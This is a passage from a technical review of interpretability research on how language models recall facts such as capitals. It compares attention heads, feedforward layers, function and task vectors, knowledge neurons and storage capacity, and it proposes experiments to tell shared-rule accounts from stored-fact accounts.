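Capitals fit less well with the idea that attention copies an unenriched subject and a feedforward layer then adds a constant vector. The vector is the same for every country, so the copied state for Poland must already favour Warsaw over other capitals, and an unenriched copy might not. If that preference comes from an attention head like the one in GPT-2 small that outputs capitals, the subject is unenriched at its own position and the head adds the capital as it copies the subject.

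### Answers that only feedforward layers produce

Geva and colleagues' own prompts may include facts that depend on late feedforward layers. Of GPT-2 XL's 1,209 prompts, 31.3% had a feedforward extraction event, but it is unclear how often attention never extracted the answer. Geva and colleagues report that attention had extracted it earlier "for 17.4% of these examples" and never did for another 10.2%, but "these examples" could mean all the prompts or only those with a feedforward extraction event.

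"These examples" could mean only the prompts where a feedforward layer extracted the answer. Feedforward layers would then be the only extractors for about 39 prompts, or 3% of the total. But they would also have found the answer before attention did in 72% of the feedforward cases, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that attention is the main mechanism. If the phrase means all prompts, feedforward layers were the only extractors for about 123 prompts and came first in only 3.7%. The second reading fits the numbers better, although the first is slightly more natural grammatically.

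Neither figure counts cases of late application, since a portable vector need not rank any particular answer first. For between 22% and 29% of the prompts, depending on how one reads the sentence, no output of either kind ranked the answer first. GPT-2 XL still answered these prompts correctly, so the answer must have come from adding several outputs, some of which could be constant updates.

### An experiment that would separate the accounts

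To decide between the accounts, researchers would have to intervene at both the subject and the last position on the same prompts. They could freeze the subject's vectors at an early layer, so that all later attention heads read those instead of the later ones. At the last position, they could replace the late feedforward outputs with their averages and leave the other tokens alone.

| Intervention | Late application | Attribute extraction | The conjecture, if the model can switch |
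|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the subject early | Answer mostly survives | Answer is lost | Answer survives, and the subject's name surfaces more clearly |
| Replace late feedforward outputs | Answer is lost | Answer mostly survives | Answer survives if the subject is enriched |
| Both | Answer is lost | Answer is lost | Answer is lost |

For the first row, the conjecture makes a prediction that a simple mixture of the two accounts does not. The earlier the layer at which researchers freeze the subject, the higher the country's name should rise at the last position before the answer replaces it, and the more the late feedforward layers should contribute.

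Running the same interventions on extractive prompts would show how much general damage they cause. The test should include both capitals and official languages, because GPT2-Medium surfaces the country only for capitals, and it should compare one-token names with longer ones. Choe and colleagues found that early attention contributes heavily to enrichment in Qwen models, so zeroing early feedforward outputs would not be enough in those models, but freezing the subject's whole vector would.

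No one appears to have published this experiment. Geva and colleagues did the first half by feeding the attention heads early versions of the subject, but they did not report whether the subject's name then appeared at the last position or whether late feedforward layers made up for the lost extraction. Lv and colleagues studied the last position closely in models up to Llama 2 7B, but did not block enrichment. They also tried to trace how the copying heads recognise that the prompt asks for a capital, and found only many scattered heads with small individual effects. Blocking one route at a time could therefore underestimate each route's effect, because another may compensate.

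## Relation vectors carried by attention heads

Before a late feedforward layer can turn "Poland" into "Warsaw", attention heads have to move information about the relation into the last position. In 2023, two groups extracted this kind of information from a model as a single vector and used it in other prompts.

### Function vectors

Todd and colleagues, in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the heads that carry the signal. They wrote prompts that list ten worked examples of a task, such as words and their opposites, and end with a new word. For each head they averaged the output at the last position over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed any relation, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the intact prompts:

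effect of a head = P(right answer, shuffled prompt with the head's average) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

They averaged this effect over many tasks and kept the strongest heads, ten in GPT-J and 100 in Llama 2 70B. In GPT-J, most of these heads are in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the answers in the worked examples. The function vector of a task is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs on that task. The same heads are used for every task, so the vectors for capitals and for opposites differ only in those average outputs.

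The researchers tested a function vector by adding it to the residual stream at the last position of a prompt that contained a query word and no examples. They added it about a third of the way through the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. On 34 other tasks, GPT-J reached 46.1% and Llama 2 70B reached 74.2%. The tests included only words that the model gets right when given ten examples, so these accuracies measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers.

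Choosing the heads made a large difference. Adding the average of the whole stream instead gave GPT-J only 9.5% accuracy. Function vectors also work in running text. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips and windmills, but adding the capitals vector makes it continue with Amsterdam.

### Task vectors

In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) took the whole residual stream at one position instead of selecting heads. One of their prompts has the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →". They recorded the stream at the last arrow after a middle layer, then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and substituted the recorded stream at the arrow after the same layer. The model should answer "Yellow". "Plum" is a dummy, chosen so that the vector contains nothing about corn.

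Inserting the vector kept 80–90% of the accuracy that the models had with examples, across 18 tasks with one-token answers and seven models of up to 30 billion parameters. Without the vector, the models reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector that conflicted with the examples in the prompt. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from a task that turns "go" into "going", the model followed the vector 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it did so 77–78% of the time.

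### Shift or trigger

A vector added partway through the network can change a word's score directly, through the unembedding, or indirectly, by changing what later layers add. A vector that acts directly is a shift. For example, it moves the residual stream from Poland to Warsaw without needing later layers to respond. If the effect is indirect, the vector is a trigger that causes later layers to find or compute the answer. A single vector can do some of each.

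The task vector must be mostly a trigger, because it overwrites everything at the arrow's position and leaves no state representing corn for it to shift. Later attention heads have to bring "Corn" to that position, and later layers have to apply the rule. The function vector and the o vector leave the rest of the stream in place, so other tests are needed to find out how they work.

| Test | A shift should | A trigger should | Function vector | o vector |
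|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert it in the last layers | Still work | Fail | Almost no effect | Works |
| Disable later feedforward layers | Still work | Fail, if those layers do the work | Inferred from the late failure | Works with the outputs of layers 18–23 replaced |
| Read it as words | Favour answers over subjects | Possibly show nothing relevant | Capitals for one task, nonsense for another | In GPT-2 small, a similar update scores countries and capitals near zero |
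| Use it for opposites in both directions | Fail | Possibly succeed | About half right | Not tried |

Function vectors and the o vector differ most clearly in which layers they work when inserted. Function vectors fail in late layers, though Todd and colleagues argue that the residual stream would carry a shift to the output equally well from any layer. They conclude that later layers must process function vectors further. They contrast this with the o vector, which they describe as most effective in late layers and nearly ineffective in early ones.

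By the same argument, the o vector's failure in early layers would count against it being a pure shift. But the failure could have a simpler explanation. Merullo and colleagues replaced feedforward outputs, so inserting the vector early also deletes that layer's own contribution, and early layers do a lot of general preparation. Adding the o vector early without deleting anything would show which explanation is right.

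There is less evidence about which later components a function vector needs. Todd and colleagues infer nonlinear computation from the vector's failure when added at late layers, but attention heads could also produce much of the effect. Geva and colleagues found that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. At layer 9 of GPT-J, information about the country may not have reached that position yet, so a capitals vector could act by changing what later heads attend to. One could test this by adding the vector while holding the later feedforward outputs at their values from a run without it, then doing the same with the heads.

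For opposites, the function vector reached 48.2% accuracy in GPT-J with the query word alone, and between 46.0% and 67.7% in five running-text prompts. Adding a fixed vector cannot map both words of a pair to each other if the unembedding is applied directly to the result. It could still map one word of every pair to the other, which would give about 50% accuracy if the test words were evenly divided between the two directions. Four of the five running-text results are above that, which suggests the function vector does more than shift the output, but accuracy split by direction would be much stronger evidence.

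### What the vectors read as

Decoding a vector into vocabulary words separates shifts from triggers less well than one might expect, because a useful shift only has to raise capitals relative to countries. Todd and colleagues therefore also constructed new vectors whose word probabilities matched those of the original function vector, either for its top 100 words or for the whole vocabulary, and tested them in GPT-J.

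| Task | Top words of the function vector | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, top 100 words matched | Accuracy, all words matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Word to opposite | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Lowercase to capitalised | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| English to French | Mostly nonsense | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
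| Present to past | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Capitals look the most like a shift. A vector that does little more than favour the same 100 words as the original keeps about 70% of its accuracy on capitals but almost none on opposites. The capitals results vary a lot between runs (standard deviations of 18.5 and 15.1 points for the two copies), so the lower score for the copy that matches the original more fully may not mean much.

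In the last column, the copies came close to matching every probability but still lost accuracy. A copy that matched exactly would point in almost the same direction as the original, because GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 entries and its vocabulary has about 50,000 words. Either small differences that barely affect the word scores matter to later layers, or the copies had the wrong length, which doesn't show in the probabilities because the vector is normalised before they are computed.

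Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran related tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, all newer than GPT-J. Each vector is the average stream with worked examples minus the average without them, rather than a sum of selected heads. In the base Llama model, adding the vector produced the right capital 66.5% of the time and the right opposite 73.8% of the time. Vectors taken from one phrasing of the question worked about as well in another (63.2% and 74.4%). These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best layer and the best multiple of the vector. The best layers were early, averaging 6.5 of 32 for capitals and 11 for opposites, as one would expect of triggers.

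Nadaf's vectors mostly decoded to incoherent words, even for tasks with over 90% accuracy. This agrees with the trigger account, but the unembedding is a poor guide to early layers. After Nadaf added the capitals vector to Llama, the logit lens ranked the correct capital among its top ten words in at most 7.8% of cases at any layer. In Mistral, adding a vector for object colours raised the same measure from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf proposes that the vectors write answers into Mistral's residual stream but only redirect processing in Llama and Gemma.

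The Llama figure probably reflects the scoring. At the last layer, the logit lens shows the model's next-word prediction, so "Warsaw" should rank near the top if the model is about to output it. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, but the lens test required the answer's first token to come immediately. An answer that begins with a quotation mark or "the city of" would therefore count as successful steering even though it failed the lens test. The early insertion layers are better evidence that these vectors are triggers.

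### Which heads carry the signal, and how it forms

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT2-Medium. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Induction heads continue repeated text like the nonsense words in the o vector test.

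Function-vector heads and induction heads are largely separate. In seven of the 12 models, the top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap. The function-vector heads were in slightly deeper layers. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten worked examples. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. When they kept the induction heads that also ranked highly as function-vector heads, removing other induction heads from models with over a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads.

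During the training of Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps. Function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000 and kept strengthening. Many of them had started as induction heads, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a compatible view. It describes middle-layer heads that continue patterns over abstract variables instead of particular words, and finds that their outputs can be treated as function vectors.

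Dong and colleagues conjecture that a task vector is a linear combination of the worked examples before it. If so, a vector formed from a single example should keep traces of that example, and more examples should average these out. The o vector comes from a prompt with one worked example, so such traces could cause wrong cities, though no one has shown that they do.

Training doesn't always produce a clear task vector at a single layer. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to infer a linear function from examples. A task vector from a three-layer model gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random guessing, but the model did better with the examples themselves. The vectors appeared only with certain prompt formats, and deeper models seemed to spread the task information over several layers.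 Yang and colleagues strengthened the vector by adding a training loss term that rewards the model for solving the task from the vector alone.

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) also applied the method of Todd and colleagues to relations in images, such as "above" and "holding", using OpenFlamingo and Qwen3-VL. A few heads again carried vectors that improved answers to prompts without examples. However, Qwen3-VL named the right object in only 26.8% of the synthetic images even with four examples, so there was little accuracy for the vectors to recover.

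### Do feedforward layers turn the heads' signal into a shift?

It is plausible that middle-layer heads write a "capital" signal at the last position and late feedforward layers then respond by adding the o vector. GPT2-Medium has both components. Yin and Steinhardt found function-vector heads in it and added function vectors around layer 8, a third of the way up, while the o vector acts in layers 18 to 23.

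Another experiment by Todd and colleagues suggests that the relation is separable from the choice of subject. They gave GPT-J lists of countries and combined vectors for three tasks to obtain a fourth:

last country's capital = last country + first country's capital − first country

The combined vector gave the right capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% for ten worked examples of the task. The same combination was right only 7% of the time for opposites. So for capitals, one part of the signal can select a country from the prompt while another part specifies its capital as the answer, and a feedforward layer could respond to the second part in the same way for every country.

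However, some of the heads' signal may not need conversion. The capitals vector already favours the names of capitals, and Chughtai and colleagues found relation heads in Pythia-2.8B that directly raise the scores of cities. Hendel and colleagues call their findings complementary to those of Merullo and colleagues and leave the relationship between them to future work.

GPT2-Medium would be a good model for testing this sequence. One could add the capitals function vector around layer 8 while the model runs on a nonsense prompt that ends in "China", then compare what the feedforward parts of layers 18 to 23 add with the o vector. If the sequence is right, these outputs should line up with the o vector, and holding them at their values from an unmodified run should remove most of the gain for "Beijing". If "Beijing" keeps its gain, the gain comes from the attention heads. If the outputs matter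 but differ from country to country, the function vector is triggering a separate lookup for each capital.

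## Shared rule or stored fact in pretrained models

A model can name capitals by applying one shared rule to every country or by looking up a separate association for each country. Both methods produce "Warsaw" for Poland, so researchers have to distinguish them by moving or removing parts of the network.

| Test | Shared rule | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Move the component's output to a prompt about another subject | The new subject's answer appears | The old subject's answer appears, or nothing useful |
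| Remove the component | Every fact of the relation suffers | One fact suffers |
| Compare the components behind two facts of one relation | They are the same | They differ |
| Ask about a subject that was absent from training | The model can still answer | The model can only guess |

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) classify tasks in a similar way in *Fact Finding*, a series of posts about how a language model recalls athletes' sports. They call a task pure memorisation if past examples don't help with a new one, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing LeBron James's team doesn't tell you Donovan Mitchell's. In a generalisation task, past examples reveal a rule that works on new cases. They call the many tasks that fall in between, such as forming English plurals, "memorisation with rules of thumb". Adding "s" works for most nouns, but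 a learner has to memorise "children".

### Why capitals need stored associations

For most countries, a model can only memorise the capital, because the country's name doesn't imply it. A few capitals follow a rule of thumb, such as Mexico City and Guatemala City, but nothing in the word "Poland" implies "Warsaw". Kraków was once Poland's capital, and a model trained on older text would have to learn that instead. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, contrasts such contingent facts with conceptual links, such as the one between "bachelor" and "unmarried".

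A constant "capital of" vector can't determine which capital is correct, so the network must store information specific to each country elsewhere. A model can therefore apply a shared rule in its late layers and still need a lookup for each country in its earlier ones.

Uppercasing follows one rule about the first letter of every word, but GPT-2 receives tokens rather than letters. "brown" and "Brown" are two entries in its vocabulary with separate embeddings, so the model has to learn from text that they belong together. It could still learn a common direction from lowercase to capitalised tokens, which a feedforward layer could add as a constant vector.

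The English past tense follows a spelling rule, with exceptions. Merullo and colleagues found that their past-tense vector worked about as well on irregular verbs as on regular ones, and they infer that GPT2-Medium encodes the relation between the tenses similarly for both. Pairing "go" with "went" is nearly as arbitrary as pairing Poland with Warsaw, so the vector probably favours past-tense forms in general, while the residual stream supplies the particular verb.

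### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual facts in BERT, a 12-layer Google model from 2018 that fills in a blank using the text on both sides. They used 27,738 facts from 34 relations, each in several phrasings, such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. For every neuron they calculated

attribution = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

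where w is the neuron's normal activity, P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that activity, and P′ is its slope. The integral adds up the effect on the answer as the neuron goes from zero to its normal activity.

For each phrasing of a fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose attribution scores were more than 20% of the highest score, then discarded those that didn't recur across most phrasings. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, mostly in the top layers. That average is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs, because they adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average fell between two and five.

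The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. The first number would be near zero for a pure lookup and near four for a pure rule. Some of the sharing may come from shared answers rather than shared relations, since the facts that Kuwait and Japan are in Asia have the same answer, "Asia".

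Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. For neurons chosen only because they were highly active, the changes were about −1.5% and −1.3%. But the 29% drop partly follows from how Dai and colleagues chose the knowledge neurons. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, their attribution formula equals P(w) − P(0), the probability lost when that one neuron is set to zero, so they had already selected neurons whose removal hurts the answer. Doubling is a somewhat fairer test.

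They also checked the neurons on text from the web. Average activity was 0.485 in texts with both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 in texts with only the subject. However, they blanked out the answer in the first kind of text and a random word in the second, so a neuron that responds wherever a city name is missing could produce a similar gap.

Their example for Ireland and Dublin suggests that some of these neurons respond to the relation. The neurons' average activity was 6.36 on a sentence describing Dublin as "the capital and largest city of Ireland" but 1.27 on one describing it as Ireland's most iconic destination. Both sentences name the country and the city, but only the first states the relation, so a neuron that detects "capital of" for any country would show the same difference. Dai and colleagues also examined neurons only at the blank, where BERT predicts the answer, so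 their method would miss associations that the model retrieves at the subject's tokens.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* applied the same search to grammar. For phrases such as "those horses", it found one neuron in layer 9 that mattered for "these" and "those", and one in layer 10 that mattered for "this" and "that". The search found the layer 9 neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those". Setting that neuron to zero also made "both", "several" and other plural words less likely, though the search hadn't used those words.

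The plural neuron is part of a shared rule by the tests in the table above, but Dai and colleagues used the same search that found it to find stored facts. Finding a small number of important neurons is therefore not evidence that the model looks up a stored fact. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which can go with singular nouns but mostly occurs with plural ones, so its rule seems to reflect which words appear together as much as grammar.

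Editing these neurons rarely changed the model's prediction. Zeroing them reversed at most 5.2% of grammatical predictions. In tests of factual edits that the paper cites, Dai and colleagues' neuron-editing method succeeded 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The paper concludes that information is concentrated at these neurons while the rest of the network determines the final prediction.

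When the researchers used ROME, the editing method of Meng and colleagues, to make GPT-2 XL write "is" after "The authors", the model still wrote "are" after "The pilots". Verb agreement in English is a clear rule, but the edit changed the verb for only one subject. ROME ties each edit to the pattern of activity that one subject produces, so its edits will look specific to a subject however the model normally gets the answer. ROME's ability to change the Space Needle's city without changing the cities of other landmarks is therefore weak evidence that the model had a separate entry for it.

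### Neurons that serve a whole relation

In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that matter for every fact of a relation. They studied the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model, on 12 relations, which included a company's chief executive and a star's constellation but not capitals.

For each relation, they ran prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:" that the model completed correctly, along with four times as many prompts about other relations. They then scored each neuron by how well its average output over the prompt separated the two groups, and took the top 3,000. They counted the outputs of all three weight matrices in each gated feedforward layer as neurons, so the 7B model has 835,584 and the top 3,000 are about 0.4% of them. Most of the selected neurons were in the middle layers.

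Setting these neurons to zero clearly lowered accuracy for most relations on 50 held-out facts, whose subjects were not used to select the neurons. Zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. This matches one prediction of a shared rule, that the same neurons help recall facts about different subjects.

But losing these neurons would also hurt a model that looks up each fact separately. If a model keeps one entry for NVIDIA's chief executive and another for its headquarters, it needs a signal for which one to retrieve. Neurons that best separate questions about chief executives from other questions may mainly provide that signal. The held-out prompts also reuse the original wording, so some of the neurons could be responding to particular words. Translating the prompts into German, Spanish, French, Chinese and Japanese partly rules this out, since zeroing the neurons found with English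 prompts lowered accuracy in nearly all of these languages.

Some facts in a relation were lost while others were not, which would not be expected if the model used a single shared operation. Accuracy fell to zero only for the countries of landmarks in the 13B model. In the 7B model, zeroing 50 neurons reduced accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% after 50,000 neurons were zeroed. Liu and colleagues suggest that relations with fewer possible answers depend on fewer neurons.

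They also examined 103 facts that the 7B model still got right without the top 1,000 neurons but got wrong without the top 3,000. When they removed only the additional 2,000 neurons, the model got just 25 of the 103 wrong. Most of these facts therefore depended on the combined contribution of many neurons, not on a small set that stored the fact.

The neuron sets for different relations also overlapped. Those for a person's occupation and an athlete's position shared 297 of their 3,000 neurons, while two random sets would share about 11. The sets for a person's mother and father shared 2,053, though the two lists also contain many of the same people. Liu and colleagues also searched for neurons tied to concepts such as "company" and "city", and found that they overlapped with the neurons for related relations, such as "city" with a company's headquarters. Some of the apparent relation neurons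 may therefore represent the kind of subject or the kind of answer. The vector from the Poland prompt is ambiguous in the same way, since it could represent "capital of" or "city".

Zeroing one relation's neurons sometimes lowered accuracy on an unrelated relation and sometimes raised it. In the 7B model, accuracy on people's mothers rose in five of the 11 tests that zeroed another relation's neurons. The effects often differed between the two models. Zeroing the neurons for a landmark's country made the 7B model better at naming the landmark's continent and the 13B model worse. A neuron set found in one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even within the same family.

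Liu and colleagues suspected that some facts survive the removal because a model stores frequent facts more robustly. They counted how many documents mention both the subject and the answer in Dolma, a public text collection of three trillion tokens. Dolma is only a proxy for Llama 2's training data, which isn't public. Surviving facts were on average more frequent than failed ones in nine of 12 relations for the 7B model (p = 0.11) and in nine of 11 for the 13B model (p = 0.03). Only the second result is significant at the usual 5% level.

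Even a solid frequency effect wouldn't settle whether the model uses a shared rule or stored facts. Frequent facts may have their own routes that bypass the relation neurons. Or every fact may use the same relation vector, with the model still recalling frequent facts when that vector is weakened because their associations were stronger to begin with.

### Athletes and their sports

*Fact Finding* tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up a fact. Nanda and colleagues chose 1,500 athletes for whom Pythia-2.8B gave more than 50% probability to the right sport out of baseball, basketball and American football. An athlete's name gives little indication of the sport, and many athletes share a first name or a surname, so the model has to combine the parts of the name and then recall the sport it memorised.

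Head 20 of layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the athlete's name, so the Google DeepMind team replaced the later layers with a fixed linear readout built from that head's weights. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. Applied as early as layer 6, the readout was still right about 90% of the time. Removing the text before the name and the attention heads from layer 2 on lowered accuracy to 85%. The model therefore retrieves the sport when it reads the name, whether or not the prompt asks about sports. Five feedforward layers (2 to 6), with about 50,000 neurons, do most of the retrieval.

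These layers can't just add up evidence from the parts of the name, for a reason that involves only addition:

(Michael + Jordan) + (Tim + Duncan) = (Michael + Duncan) + (Tim + Jordan)

A neuron that scores each part of a name and responds when the total passes a threshold cannot respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. The layers need a nonlinear step that recognises the combination of first and last name.

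Nanda and colleagues tested two ideas about that step. In the simpler one, many neurons each recognise some full names directly and write everything the model knows about those people. If so, the five layers should work independently, and the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. Neither prediction held. Cutting the connections between the layers lowered performance, especially cutting those from layer 2. The researchers also removed each neuron in turn and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects were almost uncorrelated between facts, except for two facts whose answers were both years.

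That second result suggests separate storage for each fact rather than one entry per person, though it comes from a single athlete.

In the other idea, which the Google DeepMind team calls "hash and lookup", the first layers scramble each name so that Michael Jordan and Michael Smith get unrelated vectors, and later layers store a sport for each scrambled vector. If the scrambling ignored the training data, the sport would be unreadable in the first layers, and those layers would respond the same way to famous and invented names. But a linear classifier read the sport gradually better from layer to layer, and the layers produced larger outputs for known names. A weaker version, in which the early layers scramble names and also store something about them, fits the data, but the researchers found it very hard to falsify.

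They did find one neuron with a clear role, neuron 6045 of layer 5. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport 89% of the time. Fixing its output at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron responds to baseball players in general, so it is neither a rule for the relation nor an entry for one athlete. On Wikipedia text it also responds to unrelated things, such as the word "External" in "External Links".

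The team attributes its lack of further progress to the nature of the task. In pure memorisation, no general property of the input helps to predict the output, so the intermediate states have nothing general to represent. One can always describe a neuron as a weighted list of athletes, such as 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, and the layers' output as a sum of such lists. This description is exact, but it amounts to writing out the lookup table.

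This argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish that the layers lack structure, since the researchers might have tested the wrong hypotheses. They also had only 1,500 facts to constrain about 50,000 neurons. More recently, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, gave a formula for building feedforward layers that store facts without training. Compact storage can therefore have an exact description, at least in constructed networks.

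A unit like the baseball neuron can apply to hundreds of athletes, but a capital normally belongs to one country, so grouping subjects by answer would not reduce the number of units needed. Most well-known countries also have one-token names, so the association between Poland and Warsaw could begin in the embedding.

Beckmann proposes a measure that could identify stored associations from the weights. For an output feature k with a weight w_ik from each input feature i,

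ratio for k = largest |w_ik| / sum of all |w_ik|

A ratio near 1 means that one input dominates, which Beckmann takes as a sign of recall. A hundred equal inputs give 0.01, a sign that the network is combining evidence. The features would have to come from a method such as a transcoder. Beckmann has not tried the measure on a trained model, and it would not separate rules from lookups by itself. For example, a feature that raises all capitals whenever the prompt asks for one could score near 1 even though it applies to every country, and a feature for "Austin" that depends equally on Texas and on "capital" would score 0.5.

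### The capitals that the vector did not move

When Merullo and colleagues moved the vector from the Poland prompt into other prompts, it had no real effect on 37% of the countries and territories. The vector does not just store "Warsaw", because then it would have failed on nearly all of them. But if every country used the same rule in the same way, the vector should have failed much less often.

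Merullo and colleagues attribute the failures to weak associations for rarely mentioned countries, which fits the results better than how arbitrary the answers are. The vector did fail least often on uppercasing, the task with the clearest rule, but it also failed less often on US states than on countries, even though Springfield is as arbitrary an answer for Illinois as Warsaw is for Poland.

At least two other explanations are possible. To tell them apart, the researchers could test whether GPT2-Medium names the capital when a one-shot prompt asks for it, and what happens when they add a larger multiple of the vector.

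| Explanation for a failure | Capital named when asked? | Effect of a larger multiple |
|---|---|---|
| The model barely associates the country with its capital | Mostly no | A better-known capital overtakes the right one |
| The model knows the capital but retrieves it by another route | Yes | A better-known capital overtakes the right one |
| The vector works but can't outweigh the repeating pattern in the prompt | Yes | The right capital reaches first place |

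Only the second explanation would mean that the model stores some capitals as separate facts that its shared vector can't retrieve. The published averages don't show how many failures are of this kind. But if GPT2-Medium names more than 63% of the capitals after one worked example, the vector must have failed on some countries whose capitals the model can recall, so weak associations wouldn't explain every failure.

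## Shared rule or stored fact in small trained transformers and in theory

Synthetic facts with randomly drawn answers let researchers rule out that a model is guessing from a pattern they overlooked, such as the form of a name, which they can't do with real facts. If a random number generator paired subject 17 with answer 2,304, a model that gives that answer must have stored it somewhere. The researchers also know how much information the facts contain. Because the models are small, researchers can train many of them, freeze some of their parts, or replace all the facts halfway through training.

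Such a model can still use a shared rule, because it can fetch every subject's answer with the same steps. The experiments therefore test where a model stores its facts and whether the fetching step depends on the subject.

### Facts stored in the weights

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, calculated how many facts a one-layer transformer can store in its weights. They gave every token a random embedding and kept it fixed, so the embeddings contained no information about the facts. The simplest store is a single matrix

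W = sum over all inputs x of u(x) e(x)ᵀ

where e(x) is the embedding of x and u(x) is the unembedding row of the answer to x. Multiplying W by e(x) gives u(x) plus a small amount of every other stored answer. These leftovers are small because random vectors with many entries are nearly perpendicular, but they accumulate as the matrix stores more. Nichani and colleagues proved that a matrix with d rows and d columns can hold about d² associations, up to logarithmic factors, if no two inputs share an answer. The capacity of a feedforward layer also grows in proportion to its number of weights.

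Their recall task hides a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens, and the model must produce the answer at the last position. They designed two one-layer transformers that get every fact right. One has no feedforward layer. Its heads turn "Poland" into the sum of all the answers about Poland, such as Warsaw and the złoty, and "capital" into the sum of all capitals. "Warsaw" is the only word in both sums, so it scores highest. Chughtai and colleagues found much the same addition in Pythia-2.8B. In the other design, the heads only bring the vectors for "Poland" and "capital" to the last position, and the feedforward layer stores an answer for each subject-relation pair.

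In trained models, attention and feedforward weights were largely interchangeable, and the number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of weights. The theory therefore doesn't require pretrained models to keep facts in their feedforward layers, so the differences that Choe and colleagues found between Qwen and GPT-2 are less surprising.

A counting argument shows that these designs are close to the best possible. If each answer is one of D equally likely options, the weights need at least S × R × log₂ D bits to store the answers for S subjects and R relations. The embeddings don't count toward this minimum because the researchers fixed them before drawing the facts.

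Nichani and colleagues also found that when there are many more subjects than relations, an attention head learns the relation first. At first, the model answers a question about France's capital with the capital of a random country, and later it learns which capital belongs to which country. In the early stage, the relation raises the scores of all capitals equally whatever the subject, as a constant "capital of" vector would. A shared vector could therefore form before the model learns individual facts. The proof covers a simplified head without softmax, but an ordinary softmax head went through a similar stage in an experiment.

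### Facts stored in the embeddings

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* drops the assumption that embeddings are fixed. Its design for N subjects and R relations uses these embeddings:

embedding of a subject = (v₁, v₂, …, v_R, 0)

embedding of relation j = (0, 0, …, 0, j)

Each vᵣ is a code for the subject's answer to relation r, a list of 6 log₂ N numbers that are each 1 or −1. With N = 4,096 subjects, a code has 72 entries. Its dot product with itself is 72, and one can choose the codes so that its dot product with any other is at most 54, which is enough to tell the answers apart.

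The attention part of the layer adds the two embeddings to give (v₁, v₂, …, v_R, j). The feedforward layer then computes

output = sum over r of [vᵣ − pᵣ]₊ − [−vᵣ − pᵣ]₊, where pᵣ = 2|j − r|

and [ ]₊ replaces negative entries with zero. For the relation in the question, pᵣ is 0 and the expression returns the code unchanged. For every other relation, pᵣ is at least 2, which is larger than any entry of a code, so the expression returns zero. Only the code of the requested answer remains.

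This layer applies the same rule to every subject whatever the facts are, and the subject embeddings store the answers. Doubling the number of subjects adds only six entries per relation to each embedding, whereas a feedforward layer that stores every fact would have to double in size. The model still needs one embedding per subject, so the two designs have a similar total number of parameters.

To test whether training arrives at a similar solution, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations, each pairing subjects with answers at random. With trainable embeddings, 128 entries per embedding were enough for all 65,536 facts, far fewer than the 1,153 the theoretical design would need. With embeddings frozen at random values, the models needed 512 entries.

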